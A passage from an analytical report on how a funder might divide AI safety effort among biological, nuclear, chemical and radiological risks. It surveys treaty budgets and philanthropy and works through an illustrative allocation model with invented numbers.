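| IAEA | €442.1 million (proposed for 2026) | €171.4 million |
| OPCW | €82.9 million (2026), €82.0 million (2027) | €33.2 million (2026), €34.2 million (2027) |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Just over $2.1 million (2024) | None, because the convention has no inspectorate |

Less than half of the IAEA's budget goes to preventing proliferation, so a funder who counted all of it would overstate that effort. The agency also supports nuclear power, cancer treatment and farming. It spends another €42.8 million on nuclear safety and security, but part of that goes to preventing accidents.

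The OPCW's decision divides its budget mainly between a chapter for verification and a larger one for international cooperation, administration and other costs, so it doesn't show how much the organisation spends on AI.

Published budgets can also differ from the money an organization has. The OPCW called on 32 member states to pay overdue contributions. The IAEA's members agreed to keep its budget at the 2025 level without allowing for inflation, and the agency listed €159.4 million of work for 2026 that it could do only with extra money from donors.

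The Biological Weapons Convention's published budget understates spending on the treaty, because governments also fund projects separately. The EU has given more than €14 million in voluntary funding since 2006, according to UNODA. The Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* lists an agreement under which Canada is spending 4.5 million Canadian dollars between March 2026 and March 2029 to help countries in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific join the treaty and carry it out. That project's annual cost is roughly half the convention's regular annual budget.

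The $2.1 million covers the whole convention, and UNODA's booklet gives no separate figure for the convention's support unit. In 2022 member states agreed to enlarge the unit from three people to four, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The OPCW's budget is roughly forty times the convention's, but it pays for much more work, including 210 industrial inspections in 2026. Most work on biological risk happens outside the convention, so the gap doesn't show that biology gets a fortieth of the effort.

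### Nuclear philanthropy after MacArthur

Foundations gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues between 2014 and 2020, according to *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022). About $15 million of that came from the MacArthur Foundation, which announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. It made a last round of grants worth $30 million from 2021 to 2023, according to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*.

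Toma expected the total to fall only to about $42 million, because Longview Philanthropy, a newer funder, planned to give around $10 million a year. This forecast assumed that the other donors would keep giving.

The average of $47 million hides large swings. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* lists yearly totals from a database of peace and security grants:

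| Year | Nuclear philanthropy |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

Funding fell by 68% from 2018 to 2021, but by 41% from 2016 to 2021. Much of the drop came before MacArthur announced its exit. Some of the drop may not be real, because a large multi-year grant can make funding look unusually high in the year it is awarded.

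Neither Toma nor the forecasting question gives a total for the years since MacArthur's last grants, so recent evidence must come from individual announcements. In April 2025, a group of funders led by the foundation Carnegie Corporation of New York started a consortium with $10.2 million to give away over two years (Axios, *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025). The consortium later announced its first 12 awards, totaling $5.44 million (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards*, 2026). On the same day, the foundation announced 20 grants of its own (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2026).

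The two announcements together contain about $10.7 million of new money for 24 projects. Adding their totals gives nearly $13.7 million, but that counts about $3 million twice, because eight of Carnegie's 20 grants were its share of the consortium's projects. Such double counting is common when funders cooperate, and it makes a field look better funded than it is.

That $10.7 million isn't a yearly total either, since other foundations also give to nuclear work. The field does seem short of money. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding* covers several fields that MacArthur was leaving, and reports grantees' view that nuclear security had the most acute problems because it had so few other funders.

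### Biosecurity and chemical grants

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Sentinel Bio are two of the main foundations that fund work on catastrophic biological risk. A single large funder can change a small field. Open Philanthropy gave the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security $16 million in 2017 and $19.5 million in 2019, each over three years. That was almost $6 million a year for one organisation, more than the nuclear consortium gave to its first 12 projects combined. A field that depends on one funder can also become neglected very quickly if that funder leaves, as happened in the nuclear field.

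These grants are too old to show how much funding biosecurity gets now. A fair comparison with nuclear philanthropy would cover the same years for both, include every foundation, and use a consistent rule for which grants to count.

Ordinary public health spending is the hardest to classify. Hospitals, vaccine factories and disease surveillance would save lives in a deliberate pandemic, but governments mostly pay for them for other reasons. Biology is one of the best-funded domains if a funder includes this spending, but looks poorly funded if the funder counts only work on AI and biological weapons.

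The sensible rule is to count spending by how much it would help against the threat in question, whatever its label. A seasonal flu vaccine would do little against an engineered virus, but a stockpile of good masks could do a lot. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, argues that the worst possible biological catastrophes get disproportionately little attention compared with ordinary pandemics. If so, the outcomes that matter most can be neglected even when the health budget is large.

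Work on chemical risk is hard to count because AI safety organisations usually combine it with biology. A grant for "chem-bio" evaluations might pay for five biologists and no chemists. Funders should ask who will do the work and divide the grant between the two fields accordingly when they count it. The Future of Life Institute's brief on chemical and biological weapons and the DualChem benchmark are two visible pieces of work on AI and chemistry, but neither is a funding programme, and only DualChem is about chemistry alone.

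Funders should also count companies' own work. AI developers have spent years building biology tests and classifiers, none of which appears in a list of grants. A foundation that looked only at philanthropy could pay for another biology benchmark while thinking it had found a gap.

### When a small budget is the right budget

A weapons risk can have a small budget without being neglected, because the risk may be small or more money may not reduce it. A town without mountains doesn't need an avalanche patrol, for example, and it makes sense to spend very little on stopping a volcano from erupting, however dangerous it is, because nobody knows how to do it.

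Founders Pledge's *Three simple reasons why we think pro-nuclear climate philanthropy should (at least)*, an article about nuclear energy, distinguishes causes that are "correctly underfunded" from those that are genuinely neglected. Its two signs of genuine neglect are that donors stay away for reasons unrelated to the merits, such as fear for their reputation, and that promising projects have more trouble finding money than similar projects elsewhere. Both signs are useful for weapons risks, though a funder has to look at a field's history to find them.

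Foundations seem to have left the nuclear field for different reasons. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) reports that 75 foundations made grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and only 25 in 1994. Some probably left because the danger seemed smaller as the Cold War ended, which was reasonable at the time. Others thought arms control had stalled, and many analysts doubted that private money had done much to end the Cold War.

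MacArthur left because its board decided that there was "no longer a line of sight" to its goal, according to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. The goal was to end production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025. Failing at something so ambitious is weak evidence about the tractability of more modest projects, such as keeping two rival governments in contact during a crisis.

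Some evidence also suggests that good nuclear projects can't find money. The consortium's first call drew nearly 500 applications, and according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the consortium awarded $5.4 million out of more than $68 million in promising proposals. Longview has a reason to describe the rejected proposals generously because it is raising money for this work. But even if only a quarter of that $68 million deserved funding, the total would be $17 million, about three times what the consortium gave.

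Whether MacArthur's departure made the next nuclear grant more valuable depends on how much foundations' work overlaps with what governments were already doing. Suppose governments spend $4 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk. If foundations do the same kind of work, losing all $47 million of their funding would reduce the total by about 1%, and the next dollar would be worth almost the same as before. If foundations do work that governments won't, the relevant total is $47 million, and losing a third of it is serious.

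Toma takes the second view, arguing that governments pursue narrow national interests and need outside experts to check them. This argument is convincing for independent research and unofficial talks, but much less so for guarding nuclear material, where a foundation's money would be tiny beside the government's.

The Biological Weapons Convention is short of money, but its main problem is disagreement among its member states. At their December 2025 meeting, they couldn't agree on a programme of work or even on rules of procedure (BWC Meeting of States Parties, *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties*, 2025). A donor could double the convention's budget without bringing an inspection system any closer, because a few governments can block one. Helping individual countries write biosecurity laws, as Canada is doing, is a better use of a grant because it doesn't need everyone's agreement.

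### The case for biology

The best argument for more funding for work on biological risk is that pandemics are dangerous and existing controls are weak. Founders Pledge adds that donors already have clear and tractable projects to fund.

The strongest objection to funding more work on biology is that it already gets most of the AI safety effort on CBRN risks, both from developers and from the researchers who run uplift studies. A funder who accepts that biology is the most dangerous domain could still find that another uplift study of beginners would not change anyone's decision.

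This is a good objection to funding more of the same tests, but it doesn't apply to all biological work. Screening of DNA orders is still patchy, and laboratory trials with current models are rare. A foundation that gives most of its money to biology should therefore put much of that money into physical controls and early warning, where developers have little reason to spend.

### The case for nuclear risk

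Supporters of nuclear funding can point to the size of the danger and the shortage of private money. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters thought nuclear weapons more likely than engineered pathogens to kill a tenth of humanity. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* argues that philanthropic funding fell sharply just as new nuclear dangers appeared. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, New START, has since expired, and Longview says no successor is under negotiation.

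Critics can use the same events to argue that the work fails. In 2022 Toma listed New START and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran among the field's recent achievements. New START has expired, and the Iran agreement did not prevent the crisis of 2025. If governments can undo years of effort with one decision, a grant to improve arms control may have little lasting effect.

A temporary agreement can prevent a war while it lasts, though the critics are right that results in this field are fragile. For an AI safety funder, the more serious problem is that those forecasts mostly concern countries that already have nuclear weapons, so they support giving to nuclear diplomacy but not to testing chatbots.

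### The case for chemistry

Chemical attacks are more common than biological or nuclear ones, yet developers rarely test for chemical risk properly. Companies and governments could learn more from the first good chemistry trial than from another biology trial. It could also show whether the restrictions that chemists already face are worth having.

Donors may be right to neglect chemical risk, because even a very large chemical attack would do far less harm than a pandemic. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also already spends more than €80 million a year.

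That reply defeats the case for a large chemical programme, but a few well-chosen grants would still make sense. A funder could start with a single trial of whether AI helps with larger-scale chemical work, and stop there if the trial found no effect. If it found a large effect, developers would have to rethink their use of biology tests, which would justify the grant even though chemistry is not the deadliest domain.

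### Grants for one domain or several

Some grants help against only one type of weapon. A grant for DNA synthesis screening, for instance, could pay for free screening software for small DNA companies, or for test orders that show which companies fail to catch dangerous requests. Neither would stop a chemical attack, but the benefit is easy to identify and doesn't depend on which AI model an attacker uses.

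A grant to an independent evaluator such as METR can help in several domains, because evaluators can check a developer's safeguards, look for universal jailbreaks and criticise a weak safety report for any type of weapon. They can also shift their work towards chemistry if a new model is unexpectedly good at it, which a DNA screening project can't do. Money from foundations also makes evaluators less dependent on the companies whose models they judge.

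Much of the benefit of a shared grant may go to one domain if most of the evaluator's staff specialise in it. The evaluator also needs access to unreleased models, which a foundation can't buy if developers refuse. Before giving, a funder should ask how many days of expert time each domain will get and which companies have agreed to take part.

Organisations that work on several risks create a similar problem. NTI (2026) describes work in 2025 on AI and the life sciences as well as a campaign in Nevada against new nuclear test explosions. A general grant to NTI could support either. A funder can restrict the money to one programme, but Toma argues that large, flexible grants over several years let organisations hire good people and take risks. As a compromise, a funder could give flexible money and ask for a yearly breakdown by domain, which would also make the next funder's count more accurate.

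Funders should choose between a shared grant and a domain-specific one based on the problem. Jailbreaks, theft of model weights and poor reporting affect every domain, so a shared grant suits them well. Unscreened DNA orders and poorly guarded radioactive sources each need their own solution, which a general AI safety grant probably won't provide.

### AI in a nuclear crisis

The most serious way AI could cause nuclear deaths may be by making a crisis between nuclear powers less stable, rather than by helping someone build a bomb. A crisis is stable when neither side thinks it would gain by striking first. AI might weaken that stability by helping one country find the other's hidden missiles, producing a false warning of an attack, or speeding up events until leaders have no time to check what is happening.

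Suppose two rivals each have missiles on trucks that are hard to find. Both can wait in a crisis, because enough missiles would survive a first strike to retaliate. If one rival believes the other's AI can now find its trucks, it may feel pressure to fire before it loses its missiles. That belief could start a war even if the AI doesn't work very well.

Testing a chatbot's knowledge of weapons design would do nothing about this. Tests of AI systems that give military advice could help, for example by checking whether they recommend escalation in a simulated crisis, but these would need different experts and the cooperation of defence ministries. Most of the useful grants involve diplomacy, training and research on how crises unfold. Several of the awards announced in January 2026 are of this kind:

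- $680,000 for the Atlantic Council's project on nuclear crises, which includes wargames about limited nuclear strikes
- $650,000 for New America to study how to stop a war from escalating after someone has used a nuclear weapon
- $440,000 for Inter Mediate to strengthen communication between rival nuclear powers, such as India and Pakistan
- $400,000 for the Institute for Security and Technology to train people in both AI and nuclear policy

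None of the 24 project descriptions in the two announcements mentions testing whether AI models help people make weapons. A funder interested in nuclear war would count nearly all of these projects, but one interested only in whether AI helps people make weapons would count almost none. The two funders would therefore mean different things by "nuclear is neglected", though each would be counting correctly for their own question.

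Unofficial talks between rivals look especially short of money. Those that include the United States get only $1 million to $4 million a year from philanthropy, according to Founders Pledge, itself one of the larger funders. The main drawback of such talks is that success is hard to see, because a private conversation that prevents a misunderstanding may leave no public sign.

Funders can still check whether the participants have real influence, whether they keep meeting when relations are bad, and whether officials use what they learn. Judging this takes experience in diplomacy and military command, so an AI safety foundation that moves into the field should hire someone who has it or give through a fund with that experience.

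## A worked allocation with numbers

A funder with estimates of severity, existing controls, uplift, neglectedness and tractability still has to turn them into a budget. Suppose it has 40 units of new effort to divide among the four domains, where a unit is one specialist working for a year. The numbers here are all invented to show the method.

### The formula

Each domain has three inputs:

- **A** is the expected number of deaths a year that AI adds, given existing controls but before any AI safety effort. It combines severity, uplift and controls.
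- **e** is the effort already going into the domain, which shows how neglected it is.
- **k** is tractability, roughly the share of the remaining harm that one more unit removes.

If x is the new effort, the deaths remaining each year are A × exp(−k(e + x)), where exp is the exponential function. When k is 0.05, each unit of effort prevents about 5% of the remaining deaths. About 14 units halve the deaths, and another 14 halve them again, so early units prevent many more deaths than later ones.

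To estimate A, a funder can use a method from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). For each kind of attack, the funder multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and by the harm from a success, then subtracts the result without AI from the result with AI. Suppose two groups a year try to start a pandemic, a success would kill a million people, and AI raises the chance of success from 0.10% to 0.15%. AI then adds 2 × 0.0005 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year.

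Extra effort removes the remaining harm at a proportional rate of k per unit, so the marginal return is kA × exp(−k(e + x)). As in the lifeguard example, the next unit should go wherever that return is highest. Each unit lowers the return in the domain that gets it, so in the best split every domain that receives extra effort has the same marginal return, and no other domain has a higher one.

If L is that shared return, solving for x gives x = ln(kA/L)/k − e, where ln is the natural logarithm. A domain gets nothing if this value is negative. The funder adjusts L until the amounts add up to 40. When k is the same in every domain, the next unit always goes to the domain with the most remaining deaths.

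The mathematics is decades old. Koopman (1957) studied how to divide a limited search effort among the places where a target might be, building on a 1953 paper called "The Optimum Distribution of Effort".

### The base case

Here k is 0.05 in every domain.

| Domain | A | e | Deaths a year before new effort | Marginal return of the first new unit | New units | Deaths a year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
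| Biological | 1,000 | 40 | 135 | 6.8 | 28 | 33 |
| Nuclear | 100 | 10 | 61 | 3.0 | 12 | 33 |
| Chemical | 20 | 5 | 16 | 0.8 | 0 | 16 |
| Radiological | 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 4.5 |

The first 16 units go to biology, which cuts its remaining deaths from 135 to 61, the same as nuclear. The funder then splits the other 24 equally between the two. The last unit in each prevents about 1.7 deaths a year, while the first unit in chemistry would prevent only 0.8. Chemistry would get its first unit once the budget passed about 70 units, and radiological risk at about 145.

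This allocation of the 40 units cuts expected deaths from 216 a year to 87. Giving each domain ten units would leave 131, and giving everything to biology would leave 99. Dividing the money in proportion to A ignores the effort already spent, so it would leave 93.

### Changing one input at a time

| Change from the base case | Biological | Nuclear | Chemical | Radiological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
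| None | 28 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Biological A is 100 | 2.4 | 32.4 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Nuclear k is 0.01 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biological e is 80 | 6.4 | 30.4 | 3.2 | 0 |

A funder who excludes extreme pandemics might put biological A at 100, the same as nuclear. But biology already has four times as much effort, which has cut its remaining deaths to about 14, slightly fewer than chemistry's 16. Most of the new money therefore goes to nuclear risk, and chemistry gets more than biology. This funder would give biology 2 units, while one who counts the worst pandemics but agrees on everything else would give it 28.

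The nuclear k of 0.01 could describe a company without classified knowledge, whose nuclear work achieves little. Its first nuclear unit would prevent 0.90 deaths a year, compared with 0.92 for the fortieth unit in biology. The gap is small enough that a budget of 41 units would include a little nuclear work. The calculation assumes that the ten earlier nuclear units were equally ineffective. If a government had done that work with a k of 0.05, less nuclear risk would remain, and biology's advantage would be larger.

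Nuclear risk is large even though the company gives it nothing. After the company has spent all 40 units, nuclear weapons account for 90 of the remaining deaths and biology for 18. A ministry with weapons scientists and a nuclear k of 0.05, however, should give nuclear risk 12 units.

The last row assumes that the funder forgot to count developers' own biology testing and that the true existing effort is 80. Biology's share falls from 28 units to about six, so a mistake in counting existing effort can matter as much as a large disagreement about the danger.

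Multiplying all four values of A by ten would not change the split, because the split depends only on how the domains compare. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which examines how much computing power to spend on safety research, similarly found that changing the assumptions moved the estimated level of risk more than it moved the comparisons between options. A funder can therefore be badly wrong about the total and still divide the money well, as long as its errors are similar in every domain.

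### What a test is worth

The value of information is the expected payoff with it minus the expected payoff without it. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025) traces this definition to work in the 1960s. A test is therefore worth nothing if the funder would do the same thing whatever the result.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that A for chemical risk is 1,000 instead of 20, perhaps because nobody has tested whether AI helps with large-scale chemical work. The figures below cover biological, nuclear and chemical deaths. They omit radiological deaths, which don't affect the comparison.

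Without a test, the funder can do no better than use the average for chemical A, 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 20 = 118. It then gives biology 21.3 units, nuclear 5.2 and chemistry 13.5, which leaves about 140 expected deaths a year. This split wastes most of the chemistry money if chemical A is really 20, and gives chemistry far too little if it is 1,000.

Now suppose a test costing two units would settle the question, leaving 38 to divide.

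| Test result | Chance | Biological | Nuclear | Chemical | Deaths a year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical A is 20 | 90% | 27.0 | 11.0 | 0 | 85.7 |
| Chemical A is 1,000 | 10% | 1.5 | 0 | 36.5 | 311.8 |

The expected number of deaths is 0.9 × 85.7 + 0.1 × 311.8, or about 108 a year. The test therefore prevents 32 expected deaths a year, although nine times out of ten it only confirms what the funder already believed. A funder who neither tested nor hedged, and kept the base-case split, would expect 159 deaths a year.

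A less reliable test is still useful. If it missed a real danger one time in five but never gave a false alarm, the expected deaths would be about 119. A reassuring result would leave a 2% chance that chemical A was 1,000, which isn't enough to justify spending on chemistry in this example.

The test would be worth its two units even if the chance of a large chemical risk were only about 0.7%. This assumes the result arrives before the funder has to commit the rest of the money. A laboratory trial that takes a year to plan, run and publish might miss that deadline.

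### A minimum for every domain

The same reasoning supports a small amount of testing in each domain. Tests for biological and nuclear risk can come out of their 28 and 12 units. Chemical and radiological risk get nothing in the base case, so their tests need a separate reserve.

Reserving two units for each would leave 36 for other work. If both tests found nothing, this would raise expected deaths from 87 to about 94 a year. Half-unit checks would add fewer than two deaths a year.

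Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, recommend starting with tests of this kind, which take few resources. A model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to succeed at the real one, so the evaluator can stop. If the result is unclear or worrying, the evaluator moves on to harder and more realistic tests. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly suggests starting with benchmarks, then adding questioning by experts if the scores are high.

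This works only if the cheap test is hard enough for some models to fail, and the usual multiple-choice chemistry questions are too easy for the best models. For nuclear weapons, the sensible minimum for a company may be to ask a government to run the test.

Before paying for a test, a funder can also work out which results would change the allocation. In the base case, chemistry would start to receive money if its A rose above about 43, and radiological risk would if its A rose above about 37. If nobody thinks a radiological test could justify a figure that high, the funder has little reason to repeat it every year.

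Counting only deaths also leaves out the cost of radioactive contamination. Akbari and MacKenzie (2025), in *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events*, valued a death at $11.6 million when they compared disaster-prevention projects in Iowa. At that rate, $1 billion of contamination is equivalent to 86 deaths. Radiological risk would reach the funding line if AI added about $370 million a year in expected damage, in addition to the five deaths.

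### Uncertain tails

The calculation's biggest weakness is that its most important input is also the hardest to estimate. Anterola and colleagues tried to set a numerical threshold for biological risk and concluded that the evidence was too limited to support one. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that measuring different risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, would help companies allocate safety resources consistently. But they warn that estimates of rare, extreme events are unreliable and should inform decisions without determining them.

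In the Iowa study, one extreme event dominated the total expected loss. Akbari and MacKenzie considered 16 hazards, from floods to a radiological incident, and 52 possible projects. The expected yearly loss was $7.6 billion with a Covid-like disease outbreak included and $903 million without it. About 86% of the outbreak's cost came from valuing each of roughly 500,000 injuries or hospitalisations at $1.16 million. A lower value for hospitalisations would have changed the total more than any new information about tornadoes.

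In the worked example, a funder can compare three plans under three possible values of biological A:

| Plan | Deaths a year if biological A is 100 | If it is 1,000 | If it is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 biological, 32.4 nuclear, 5.2 chemical | 41 | 149 | 1,229 |
| 28 biological, 12 nuclear | 57 | 87 | 387 |
| 40 biological | 83 | 99 | 264 |

Spending too little on biology could be a much worse mistake than spending too much. The first plan could lead to 965 more deaths a year than the best plan for the same conditions, while the third could lead to at most 42 more. A funder who thought the three values equally likely would use their average, 3,700, and give biology all 40 units.

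However, the value of 10,000 accounts for 90% of the total behind that average, so anyone who can persuade the funder to accept a more extreme scenario can capture the whole budget. The funder should therefore publish the split with and without the extreme scenario, as Akbari and MacKenzie did for their total. Koessler and colleagues also suggest having different people estimate different stages of an attack, which makes it harder for one person to steer the result.

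### Attackers who switch and safeguards that overlap

The formula treats each domain as separate, so it doesn't account for attackers who switch weapons. Suppose half of the deaths that chemistry work prevents would happen anyway because the attackers would use ordinary bombs. The true return on chemistry work is then half what the formula gives. In the case where biological A is 100, chemistry's allocation would fall from 5.2 units to zero.

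If better biology safeguards push some attackers to switch to chemistry, chemical A rises and work on chemistry becomes more valuable. *Modeling a Multitarget Attacker–Defender Game with Budget Constraints* covers attackers who respond to defences. The defender's best plan still equalises marginal returns, but each return includes the indirect effects on other targets. A funder can approximate this by estimating, for each project, what share of the blocked attackers would try something else and how much harm they would do.

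Shared safeguards cause the opposite error, because the formula counts a project's benefit in only one domain. Suppose a project to fix jailbreaks is half as effective in each domain as specialised work, so its k is 0.025. After the base-case allocation, 87 deaths a year remain across all four domains. One unit of this project would prevent about 2.2 of them, compared with 1.7 for another unit of biology or nuclear work.

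If the funder could spend as much as it liked on shared work of this quality, the best plan would be 30 units for shared work and 10 for biology, leaving about 77 deaths a year. This result depends heavily on assuming that shared work has half-strength in every domain. Its real strength could be much lower. For instance, a jailbreak fix doesn't stop an attacker who uses an open model.

Akbari and MacKenzie likewise assumed that the four general projects, which covered all 16 hazards, were half as effective at reducing damage as more specific ones. Even so, two of those four were among the four projects chosen at a budget of $600,000. The remedy is to list shared projects separately and add up their benefits across the domains before comparing them with anything else.

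### Fixed costs

The formula allows a funder to buy any amount of nuclear work, such as 12.0 units or 0.3, but real programmes have a minimum size. A nuclear team may need security clearances, a secure room and an agreement with a government before it can test anything.

Suppose these preparations use up some of the 40 units without preventing any deaths. If they take five units, starting the nuclear programme leaves about 96 deaths a year, slightly fewer than the 99 from giving everything to biology. If they take ten, it leaves 106, and the funder should stay out of nuclear work. The break-even point is about seven units.

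When projects are all-or-nothing, a bigger budget can also push a project off the best list. In the Iowa study, raising the budget from $600,000 to $700,000 added two projects and dropped one that had been worth funding before. A funder with large fixed costs should compare a few complete plans, since deciding one unit at a time could leave it with a partly built laboratory.

### False precision

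The exact base-case answer is 28.03 units for biology and 11.97 for nuclear, but neither the decimals nor even the difference between 28 and 25 is meaningful. Similarly, *On the true detection probability* (2023) notes that a mathematically optimal search plan is optimal only for the probabilities the analyst supplied, which may not match where the target really is.

One response is to look for a range of spending that works acceptably under many assumptions. Yao (2017), in *A Resource Allocation Model for Deep Uncertainty (RAM-DU)*, did this for a large oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, using the same exponential shape for the effect of spending. With the initial inputs, the best amount to spend before a spill was either nothing or $1.2 billion, depending on what else the money could do. Yao then varied the inputs to create hundreds of versions of the problem. Spending between $244 million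 and $529 million achieved at least 91% of the best possible result in all of them. When Yao raised the standard to 93%, the range shrank to $387 million to $408 million, and no amount met a higher standard in every version.

The funder can apply the same method to the three values of biological A, with any money not spent on biology going to nuclear risk. If it will accept up to twice the lowest possible number of deaths in each case, it can give biology anywhere from 21 to 39 units. If it will accept only 50% more than the lowest number, the range is 28 to 30. The wider range better reflects what the funder knows and leaves room for practical matters such as which specialists are available.

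*Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty* (Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled, 2019) examines how much a more cautious defence budget raises expected losses when nobody can put reliable probabilities on an attack. In its hypothetical example, a country divides its budget between high-tech forces, which usually limit damage better, and traditional forces, which are less likely to fail catastrophically. With 20% of national income to spend, the best split on the central estimates gave traditional forces 10.8%. Raising this to 12.2% by spending less on high-tech forces increased the expected loss only from 5.27% to 5.41% of consumption. The more cautious split kept the loss below a chosen limit of about 21%, even if the estimates were wrong by 71%.

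Other defence planners have used similar methods. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (2016) tested mixes of air-launched weapons against thousands of possible twenty-year series of military campaigns. Stranlund and Field (2006), in *On the Production of Homeland Security Under True Uncertainty*, defined security as immunity to unacceptable losses and divided a fixed budget between the routes a terrorist might use. A small AI safety funder could learn a lot from just ten scenarios in a spreadsheet.

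### Floors and review dates

A spending floor is a simple way to get some of this protection. Suppose the funder always puts at least two units into reducing chemical risk, separately from any testing. If the base-case inputs are right, the floor leads to about two extra deaths a year. If chemical A is really 1,000, it prevents about 71. A floor also keeps a few chemists on the staff, so the funder can expand the work quickly if a test gives a bad result.

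However, floors can become a way to avoid choosing. A floor of ten units for each of the four domains would use up the whole budget and produce the even split, which leaves 131 deaths a year. A floor should be just large enough to keep the funder informed and able to expand.

The funder should also set a review date and record what would change the split sooner. With the other inputs at their base-case values, these are the points at which a domain would gain or lose all its new funding:

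| Domain | Funding now | What would change that |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 28 units | Stops if A falls below about 84 |
| Nuclear | 12 units | Stops if A falls below about 30 |
| Chemical | None | Starts if A rises above about 43 |
| Radiological | None | Starts if A rises above about 37 |

The chemical estimate would only have to double, whereas the biological one would have to fall by more than 90%. The funder should therefore check the chemical estimate more often, perhaps whenever a much stronger model comes out. It should also review the nuclear estimate after events such as Iran's suspension of cooperation with inspectors in 2025.
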